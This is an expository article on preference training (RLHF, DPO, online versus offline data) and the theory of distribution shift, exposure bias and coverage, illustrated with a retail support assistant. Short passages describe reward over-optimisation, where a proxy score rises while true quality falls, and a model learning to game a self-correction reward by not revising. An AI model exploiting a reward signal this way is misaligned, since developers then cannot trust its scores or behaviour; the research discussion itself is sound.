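# Preference training on a model's own outputs as a response to distribution shift between training and deployment

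## The gap between training and deployment, and how RLHF and DPO work

Preference training comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet, and usually after the model has learned to imitate worked examples. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method from 2023.

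Machine-learning systems tend to do worse when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, a difference researchers call distribution shift. A deployed language model continues text it has just written, in answer to prompts its developers did not choose, whereas in much of its training it continues other people's text, in answer to a fixed list of prompts. RLHF scores answers that the model writes itself during training, so its effects might carry over to deployment better than those of imitation. The strength of this argument depends on which difference between training and deployment we consider.

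### Three gaps in one support assistant

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a language model on replies that its human support agents wrote last year, and then lets the model answer customers.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the reply already written. During fine-tuning the prefix is always the agent's text, but in use the model writes it. This difference is called prefix shift, or exposure bias. For example, if the assistant falsely writes in its second sentence that it has issued a refund, the rest of the reply has to follow from a sentence that no agent would have written. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that training on outside text may fail to correct errors that arise only after the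 model's own prefixes. A separate theory addresses whether such errors accumulate as the answer grows longer.

Answer shift concerns whole replies. The agents wrote three curt lines, whereas the fine-tuned model writes three courteous paragraphs and sometimes invents a returns policy. No agent ever invented one, so neither the agents' replies nor comparisons between them would show that doing so is bad.

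Prompt shift is a change in what customers send the assistant. The retailer opens in Portugal, recalls a kettle, and finds some customers trying to argue the assistant into a discount, none of which appears in last year's logs. *Viola* (2021) describes a similar shift in a voice chatbot. The chatbot's training conversations were mostly typed, between well-behaved people of roughly equal standing. In use, it received error-prone speech transcripts, very short replies, and users who were sometimes capricious or malicious and did not treat a bot as an equal.

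Sampling the training answers from the model itself directly addresses prefix shift and answer shift. Each token then follows a prefix the model wrote, and a judge who reads the answer can mark down the invented returns policy. Prompt shift remains, because the model is still answering last year's questions. The training may still generalise to new questions, but this needs testing because the method does not guarantee it.

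Practical systems often narrow several of these gaps at once, which makes the gaps easy to confuse. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2022) describes a real customer-support system that picks its replies from a pool of templates instead of writing them. Its developers would not deploy a model trained only on human-to-human conversations directly to customers. They first had it rank the templates during live customer contacts and showed the top few to human agents, who could accept a suggestion, choose a different template, or report that no template in the pool was suitable. The agents' choices became the data for a second round of training. This second round is relevant to answer shift because the agents were judging the system's own suggestions. It is also relevant to prompt shift because the customers were real and current, but that benefit came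 from where the team collected its prompts and would have been there whichever model made the suggestions.

Longer conversations blur the line between prefix and prompt, because by the tenth turn the prompt includes nine earlier replies by the assistant. Developers often cut logged conversations off before the last reply and have the model write only that reply, so the earlier assistant turns still come from someone else. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of a maths tutor. The logs contain clean lessons led by an expert. The deployed tutor makes a small slip in its first turn, the pupil objects or gets confused, and the conversation becomes a kind that the tutor's training did not include. Having the model write all the tutor's turns during training removes this shift, but someone then has to play the pupil. If another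 language model plays the pupil, its behaviour introduces a new mismatch. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users guided only by a prompt tended to accept wrong answers or give the solution away. This mismatch in the user's turns is another case of prompt shift, which sampling from the tutor cannot fix.

### From imitation to a reward

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers, given a prompt. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

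π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation step, adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the average logarithm of this product over a dataset of expert answers. The tokens to the right of each bar in the formula come from the expert during training but from the model during deployment, which is the prefix shift.

Imitating good answers also doesn't teach a model what to avoid. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. A demonstration is one polite reply for the model to copy. Preference data add a worse reply, such as telling the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it, and a label that ranks the two. Unlike SFT, RLHF can use the worse reply, and it does so in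 three steps.

Developers first collect preference pairs. The model that came out of SFT writes two answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer.

They then fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score r(x, y). It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

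P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the theory of discrete choice, in which a judge perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the one that seems higher. The formula is exact if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, but it is best treated as a convenient approximation to how people choose. Training maximises the probability of the observed labels by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

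The last step trains the policy to score well without moving too far from where it began:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with x from the prompt dataset and y from π_θ

Here E means an average, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In this objective it is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the trained policy writes. Most authors call this direction reverse KL, though Zeng and colleagues call it "forward". The number β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops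 the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing once the ratio has left a narrow band around 1, so that no single batch can change the policy very much.

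In SFT, both the prompt x and the response y come from a dataset. In deployment, the user writes x and the policy generates y. RLHF also takes y from the policy, but still takes x from a dataset. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for RLHF's final reinforcement learning stage. Lambert also notes that a complete episode in the standard set-up is one prompt and one answer, so the answer has no effect on the next prompt. In deployment, users can respond to the model's answer, so it can affect what they write next.

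### DPO: the same objective without the reinforcement learning

RLHF in this form is laborious because it needs a separate reward model, constant sampling, and an algorithm with a reputation for instability. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has a closed-form solution and that, with some algebra, one can train a model towards that solution directly from the preference pairs.

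Take a single prompt. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's own answers, so they merge into one average, that of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, of the average of

log π(y | x) − log[ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets, if that quantity summed to 1 over all possible answers. It does not, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). The sum depends on the prompt and the rewards but not on the policy, so dividing by it leaves the location of the minimum unchanged. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

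π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale.

For example, a customer writes that a parcel marked as delivered never came, and only two replies are possible. Reply A asks for the order number and offers to open a trace, and reply B tells the customer to ring the courier. The reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. A's weight becomes 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and B's stays at 0.8, so Z is 2.28 and the best policy gives A 65% and B 35%. With β at 1, the pull towards the reference is stronger, and A gets only 40%.

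For a real model nobody can compute Z, since it is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term β log Z(x) is the same in both, and so it cancels:

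P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[π_opt(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π_opt(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)] )

The parcel example confirms it. A's probability grew by a factor of 3.24, whose logarithm is 1.18. B's shrank by a factor of 0.44, whose logarithm is −0.82. The difference is 2, and multiplying by β gives 1, which is the gap in reward we started from. One can read the reward off the policy. To get the DPO loss, put the policy in training in place of the optimal one and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label:

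L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss on a label that favours A is 0.69. When the policy has reached 65% and 35%, the loss is 0.31. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The more the policy's implied rewards favour the wrong reply, the larger the update's weight, which falls from 0.5 to 0.27 in this example. If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling past 0.31. The policy settles at 65% and 35% only if labellers disagree, choosing A in about 73% of comparisons.

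The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so when more than two replies are possible, it can fall even as the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose the reference gives A 2% and B 8%, with the other 90% spread over replies that nobody compared. Training could bring A down to 1% and B down to about 0.54%, and the loss would again be 0.31, although the preferred reply would be half as likely as before. About 8.5 percentage points of probability would have moved to the uncompared replies, and the loss doesn't measure whether those are any good. In *Lecture 6*, which accompanies his textbook, Lambert reports the effect in a real run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin between chosen and rejected answers widened while the chosen answers' log-probability could still drift down. Theoretical work on coverage studies how far a set of answers constrains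 a policy's behaviour outside that set.

### Whose answers, and how old

DPO is a loss, though people often speak of it as a way of getting data too. The RLHF objective averages over the policy's own answers, so optimising it by reinforcement learning requires sampling from the policy. The DPO loss averages over pairs in a dataset and can be computed on any pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage, since it allows training on another model's answers. It also means that, although DPO is mathematically linked to RLHF, training with it need not involve sampling from the policy. When DPO is run on pairs of replies by the retailer's agents, it computes token probabilities along the agents' prefixes, exactly as SFT does, so prefix shift and answer shift remain as they were after SFT.

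On-policy data are answers from the model being trained, in its current or nearly current state. Off-policy data come from people, other models, or a much earlier version of the same model. Online training collects and scores new answers during training, while offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues separate these distinctions because the first concerns who wrote the answers and the second concerns when. Training can therefore be both online and off-policy, as when a developer asks a stronger model for new answers every hour.

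In practice, the share of answers written by the model being trained varies widely. When training is fully off-policy, the model writes none of them. According to Lambert, every preferred answer used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters, and every rejected answer came from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. A year earlier, Tülu 3 was trained on a pool of answers from many models, including some of its own.

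The DPO recipe as first published samples both answers from the starting model once, has people label them, and trains on the result. These data are on-policy at the first update but become off-policy as training changes the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also allowed developers to reuse a public dataset instead of collecting new labels. If the model that generated its answers is not available, developers first fine-tune their own starting model on the preferred answers. This reduces answer shift by moving the model towards the data.

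Iterative DPO samples a new set of answers after each pass through the dataset, but answers can be refreshed more or less often. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this frequency with a parameter s, the number of training steps between updates of the copy of the model that generates the answers. When s is infinite, training is offline. They also tested s at 100, 10 and 5, which they call semi-online, and at 1, where the latest version of the model generates every answer. They used the DPO loss throughout, so any differences between the settings are due to the age of the answers and not to the algorithm.

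Each new set of answers from the model needs new preference labels, and people cannot supply them at every training step. In the same study, an existing reward model scored several answers to each everyday request, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair. Online DPO on open-ended requests therefore uses a reward model again, although DPO had made one unnecessary. For maths problems, a program compared the final result with a known solution.

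Even PPO is only nearly on-policy. Lambert says it is common to take one to four gradient steps per batch, and the batch is slightly out of date after the first. Large systems add to this lag because they generate answers on one set of processors and train on another, and waiting for the two to synchronise exactly would slow everything down. The generating and training software also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters, and engineers correct for this. A lag of a few steps is small compared with the difference between a model and a support agent.

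In standard RLHF, the policy trains on answers it wrote seconds or minutes earlier, but the reward model that scores them was trained on pairs that the SFT model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those pairs. The retailer's assistant might drift towards long, reassuring replies of a kind that appeared in no comparison, and the reward model would still have to score them. Sampling from the policy removes the answer shift between the policy and its own training data, but a new one develops between the policy's answers and the reward model's training data.

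For this reason researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, from the gold reward, which stands for true quality in an experiment. The gold reward might come from human ratings or from a larger reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The KL penalty limits it by keeping the policy close to the model that wrote the pairs. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and refit the reward model, but this requires another round of labelling. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to become outdated, but the reward implied by its policy is still based on the original pairs. Because the method never samples during training, a drift towards bad replies can also go unnoticed until someone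 runs the model.

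## Theory: do errors accumulate when a model continues its own text?

People who argue for training a model on its own answers often assume that a mistake produces a prefix unlike any in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely, and so on to the end of the answer. Prefix shift would matter little if the model continued as well after a mistake as before it. Robotics researchers worked out this argument about compounding mistakes before large language models existed, and much of the later theory qualifies it.

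### The quadratic bound and DAgger

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions in each situation. SFT is one case. The expert is the support agent, the situation is the prompt plus the prefix, and the action is the next token.

Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with T²ε. The growth is quadratic in T because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and one mistake can affect all the steps after it. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the excess would be at most Tε.

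A model that slips with probability 0.001 at each token makes one slip on average in a 1,000-token answer. If it recovers at once, each slip spoils only one token, so the expected number of spoiled tokens is 1. If a slip instead spoils every token from that point on, token t is spoiled with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, the chance of at least one slip by then. Summing over all 1,000 positions gives about 368 spoiled tokens. For a 100-token answer, the expected number is 0.1 with recovery and 4.9 without. Making the answer ten times as long therefore multiplies the expected number of spoiled tokens by 10 if the model recovers and by about 75 if it does not.

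*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a sequence predictor faces the same prefix shift as a model trained with SFT. With the same slip rate and length, his formula gives about 284 mistakes, fewer than 368 because a second slip can cancel the first.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records what the expert would do in each situation the policy reaches, adds those answers to the dataset and trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data. For the retailer, this would mean letting the assistant falsely claim that it has issued a refund, and having an agent write what should come next.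 The training data would then include situations that the assistant's own mistakes lead to. In a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Researchers call a problem with a small u recoverable. If an expert could always repair a slip within 20 tokens, u would be 20, and the expected loss in the 1,000-token example would be about 20 tokens. But if the assistant's false statement triggers an irreversible payment, even an expert can't repair the error, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

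### From expert corrections to rewards

DAgger needs an expert to continue the learner's flawed text token by token, and people are too slow for that. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which needs no expert. It randomly replaces words in the training prefix with the model's own predictions but keeps the original next word as the target. Suppose an agent wrote "I have opened a trace" and the model's prediction changes "opened" to "issued". The target is still "a trace", so the model learns to write that it has issued a trace. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) repeats Huszár's objection that mixing in predictions this way violates the framework behind ordinary language-model training.

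Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning instead, also in 2015. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe the idea, it trains a model to respond to its earlier mistakes by correcting them instead of making more. To see how a single reward for a whole answer can do this, write out the direction in which training moves the parameters:

average of r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y from π_θ

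SFT uses the same sum, except that y comes from the expert and the weight r(x, y) is always 1. When training uses a reward, the model writes every prefix in the sum, including those that contain errors. Suppose the assistant writes two replies that both begin with the false refund, but one then admits the mistake and the judge scores it higher. The update makes the admission more likely after that prefix, even though no agent ever wrote such an admission. The same applies to DPO on fresh samples, which computes its log-ratios along prefixes that the current model wrote.

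But a reward carries less information than a correction. DAgger's expert names the right action at each step, whereas a reward is one number applied to every token in the answer. Schmidt notes that sampled text often earns little or no reward, which makes the estimated update direction very noisy. And if none of the sampled replies admits the mistake, the judge has no admission to reward. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, took an intermediate approach. They extended interactive imitation to use information about how much loss each action leads to, which earlier methods could not use.

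### Measuring the damage in ordinary text

By 2019 researchers had proposed many remedies for exposure bias, but few had measured how much harm it did. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and gave it 20 words from an article, followed by a prefix taken from either the real article or the model's own output. The model then wrote another 20 words. If errors accumulate, these words should be clearly better after the real prefix, and the advantage should grow as the prefix gets longer.

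The advantage was about 1% or less on automatic measures of quality and diversity, and stayed roughly flat as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results. Human raters scored text quality at 3.61 out of 5 after real 60-word prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own.

He and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for the next word with the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for Wikipedia, so they used one model as the source of "true" text and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's probabilities were at most about 3% further from the truth after its own prefixes than after true ones. Shuffling the words of the true prefixes raised the distance by almost 90%, so the test could detect damage. The damage faded as the model continued writing after a shuffled prefix. In DAgger's terms, u seems to be small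 for this kind of text.

Wikipedia is an easy test, however, because a sentence can still read well after one that gives a wrong birth year. In a calculation, a wrong number in the second line can make everything below it wrong. The models were also small by current standards. He and colleagues warn that their ratios measure only sensitivity to the prefix, so a model that ignored all previous words would pass. They found that ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without human-written prefixes, mostly did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, but its developers acknowledge that its text is worse than an ordinary language model's.

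### When a fixed dataset is enough

Schmidt gives a reason why a model trained on other people's prefixes might also work well on its own, as do He and colleagues. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so fitting the model to each next token in human text also fits its distribution over whole texts, which it samples from in use. With a perfect fit there would be no prefix shift. In practice the data are limited and the fit is imperfect, so it matters how quickly the resulting error grows with length.

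*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) answers this question for a realizable expert, meaning one whose behaviour the trained model can represent exactly. It counts the answers that depart from the expert at any point, rather than counting errors step by step as the older analysis does.

Suppose an expert always continues a given prefix in the same way, and let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in an answer. This probability is the same whether the learner is tested on the expert's text or continues its own text in use, because the two texts are identical up to the first departure. After departing, the learner can lose at most R, the highest total reward an answer can earn, so its expected loss is at most R·ρ.

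The second half of the argument concerns how small ρ becomes. Foster and colleagues proved that, after training on n demonstrations with SFT's usual logarithmic objective,

expected loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner has to choose between. If an answer gets a single score, R does not grow with length, and neither does the bound. If every token can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem in which every method loses an amount proportional to T/n, even if it can query the expert on its own states and the expert can recover from any slip at a cost of 1. Without further assumptions, then, online imitation has no worst-case advantage.

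This is compatible with the 368 lost tokens, because that calculation took the slip rate as given. At that rate, about 63% of 1,000-token answers contain a slip. Under the theorem, training on ten times as many demonstrations cuts the upper bound on that share to a tenth, regardless of answer length.

The result depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still do better. Real writers also vary their wording, and when the expert's choices are random, the error shrinks only as 1/√n. Even then, online methods are no better in the worst case.

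A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out particular problems in which interaction helps, and Foster and colleagues constructed several. In one, the expert's first move is extremely hard to imitate. A learner that can query the expert at the second step doesn't need to imitate that move, because it can learn to correct for whatever first move it made. In another, the expert reports how valuable each action is. A learner needs only a few episodes if it gets these values on its own trajectories, but getting them on the expert's trajectories doesn't help. This case is the closest to RLHF, where a reward model scores answers that the policy chose. The examples show what is possible in principle, but Foster and colleagues call some of them contrived and don't estimate how common such problems are in practice.

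Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly followed the theory. Policies that imitated a simulated walker and an Atari player did not fall significantly further behind the expert over longer runs. The result was less clear for a transformer that had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because its loss increased with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and support the explanation with a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the network's weights.

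### Experts that the student cannot copy

Realizability is a demanding assumption for a small model that learns from a much larger one. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai et al., 2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger in which the expert is another language model. The student writes an answer, the expert computes the probability it assigns to that answer, and training reduces the student's reverse KL divergence from the expert. Computing these probabilities takes far less work than asking a person to continue every prefix.

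Zhang and colleagues guaranteed a realizable expert by creating it from the student's base model with reinforcement learning. They then trained the original base model to imitate this expert on three tasks: Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target; GSM8K, which contains school maths problems; and DeepScaleR, which contains harder maths problems. On all three, SFT matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

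SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside sources. For Countdown, these were ready-made correct solutions. For GSM8K, they were answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The same pattern appeared on Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training. SFT on the outside answers also made the model forget more general knowledge.

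Zhang and colleagues explain this without any accumulation of errors. Suppose the expert solves a problem elegantly 99 times out of 100, in a way the student can't reproduce, and otherwise gives a plodding solution that the student can. An offline learner then needs 100 demonstrations on average to find one it can use. More generally, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives an answer and the probability that the expert does. In this example C is 100. In the hardest cases, the loss of any offline method is at least proportional to C · log|Π| / N for N demonstrations, until it reaches its maximum. In on-policy distillation, the student proposes plodding solutions itself, and the expert's probabilities can help separate the good ones from the bad.

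The proof treats a whole answer as a single action, so it does not involve prefix shift. The advantage comes from reducing answer shift, and it also depends on whether the expert gives higher probability to the better answers among those the student can give. When Zhang and colleagues distilled the same 1.5-billion-parameter student from two 7-billion-parameter experts, its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one expert but only to 27.1% with the other.

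Realizability may not be why SFT succeeded in these experiments. The realizable experts came from training the base model on its own samples, so their answers were probably already close to what the student would write. That closeness could also explain the success, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues did not try on-policy distillation from the outside experts on these tasks, so their claim that it would have done better rests on their theorems and on other groups' experiments.

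These results all concern imitation, where the aim is to match an expert. Preference training aims to improve on the model it starts from, and its labels rank answers without showing the best possible one. Foster and colleagues' theorem applies most directly to the SFT stage, where it gives a reason to doubt that prefix shift alone makes long answers deteriorate. It does not establish that offline DPO is as good as RLHF. Swamy and colleagues proved equivalence theorems for preference training, but these rest on separate assumptions. Zhang and colleagues showed that SFT could copy a policy that on-policy reinforcement learning had already produced, but not that a fixed dataset could have produced that policy in the first place.

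Their argument about answers that the student can't give is easier to apply to preference training. Preference pairs from a much stronger model may rank two answers that the trained model would almost never write, and give little information about the ones it does write.

### Learning to correct its own mistakes

Research on self-correction is closer to preference training because it uses a reward instead of an expert. A model solves a problem, is told in a fixed instruction that its solution may contain an error, and tries again without knowing whether the first attempt was right. The second attempt has to continue from any mistakes in the first.

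Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On the MATH benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt than on its first, correcting its answers to 4.6% of the problems but changing right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. The researchers then built a fixed dataset that paired the model's wrong solutions with correct ones, and fine-tuned the model to produce the correct solution after the wrong one, a method they call Pair-SFT. They also developed SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes both attempts during training and a program checks the answers.

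| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Pair-SFT on fixed corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

To find out why Pair-SFT helped so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked how often the model corrected two sets of first attempts during training. The original model wrote one set, which stayed fixed, and the model being trained wrote the other. As training went on, the model corrected more of the fixed attempts, including slightly more on problems outside the training set. Its correction rate on its own attempts fell substantially, because it had learned to correct mistakes it no longer made.

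The same thing happened in programming, with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%, so a test on those programs alone would have shown little difference between the two methods. But when each model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 with SCoRe.

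Foster and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. It concerns a learner that imitates an expert's complete behaviour, whereas Kumar and colleagues assembled their correction data from separate answers. Every first attempt in the Pair-SFT data was wrong, and the model should not reproduce those attempts.

Sampling from the model wasn't sufficient either. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earned the same reward. SCoRe makes this harder by training in two stages. The first stage rewards good second attempts and uses a KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for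 the reverse. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

The method in the third row of the table is most like standard RLHF, which also rewards single answers. Training the model on its own samples made its first attempts much better, but its revisions still made them worse on balance. On-policy training exposes a model to its own mistakes, but whether the model learns to recover from them depends on what the training rewards.

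Later work by Sinha and colleagues supports the idea that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, adding a number from a supplied list each time. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. At turn 100 they checked only whether the model had added the right number to the previous total, so an error in that total did not lower its score. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. In this task the error rate rises with the number of earlier errors, whereas the 368-token calculation assumed it was constant.

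Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have weakened the tendency to continue a text in a way that matches what came before. Another possible explanation they give is that these models did not see their reasoning from previous turns and did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new turn. Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced the effect in models that do not reason first, without further training.

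## Theory: what preference data can teach about answers they do not contain

As the earlier DPO example showed, training on preference pairs can raise the probability of replies that appear in none of the pairs. Theorists have asked when this happens and whether training on replies the model writes during training prevents it.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a customer's parcel never arrived and the retailer's assistant can give only three replies. Reply A offers to trace the parcel, reply B tells the customer to ring the courier, and reply C promises an immediate refund. The dataset compares A with B many times but never includes C, and labellers choose A over B two thirds of the time.

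The reference policy finds A and B equally likely. With β at 1, the DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that makes A twice as likely as B. Two very different policies do so:

| | Reference | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open a trace | 0.49 | 0.653 | 0.02 |
| B: ring the courier | 0.49 | 0.327 | 0.01 |
| C: immediate refund | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.06 | 3.66 |

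Both policies have learned the labellers' preference between A and B, and their DPO losses are identical, but the second policy promises almost every customer a refund.

The KL penalty in RLHF distinguishes the two policies because it averages over answers sampled from the policy itself. In the second policy, C makes up 97 of every 100 samples, and each contributes log(0.97/0.02), or 3.88. A and B contribute −3.20 and −3.89, but they make up only three of every 100 samples, so the average is 3.66. With β at 1, RLHF would produce the second policy only if the reward model scored C about 7 points above A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead that large means labellers would prefer C to A in 999 of 1,000 comparisons.

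The penalty reflects only how rarely the reference policy promised refunds, so it would discourage the model from giving C just as strongly if C were the best reply.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that this weakness is general. They express it in terms of coverage, which compares the probability a policy assigns to each answer with the probability the reference policy assigns to it.

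Global coverage: π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_global, for every policy π, every answer y and every prompt x that can occur in training

Local coverage: π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_local, for the same answers and prompts, but only for policies whose average reverse KL from π_ref is within a set limit

In the example, C_global is 50, because a policy that always writes C gives it 50 times its reference probability. With a KL limit of 0.06, no policy can give C more than about 8.5%, so C_local is only 4.2. With a limit of 1, C can reach 43%, and C_local is 21. Both definitions treat the prompts as fixed, so the theorems apply to answer shift, not prompt shift.

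Song and colleagues assume that the answers in the dataset come from the reference policy and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a bounded true reward. They also assume that each method learns this reward with a small mean squared error e on the reference policy's answers. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by its policy. The trained policy then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C_global·√e with DPO and C_local·√e with RLHF.

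The result for RLHF also assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so another policy can do better on the RLHF objective only if its gain in average score exceeds β times its KL. That gain is at most 2R′, so the KL can't exceed 2R′/β, and the data need to cover only the policies within this limit.

DPO has no such limit. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the reference policy gives the third answer zero probability. If training leaves the first two with slightly too little probability, say 99% in total, the remaining 1% goes to the third. The implied rewards of the first two are still almost exactly right, but the reverse KL is infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Offline methods such as DPO therefore need global coverage for any guarantee, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF. The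 proof shows that a bad policy can satisfy DPO's criterion, not that training would find it.

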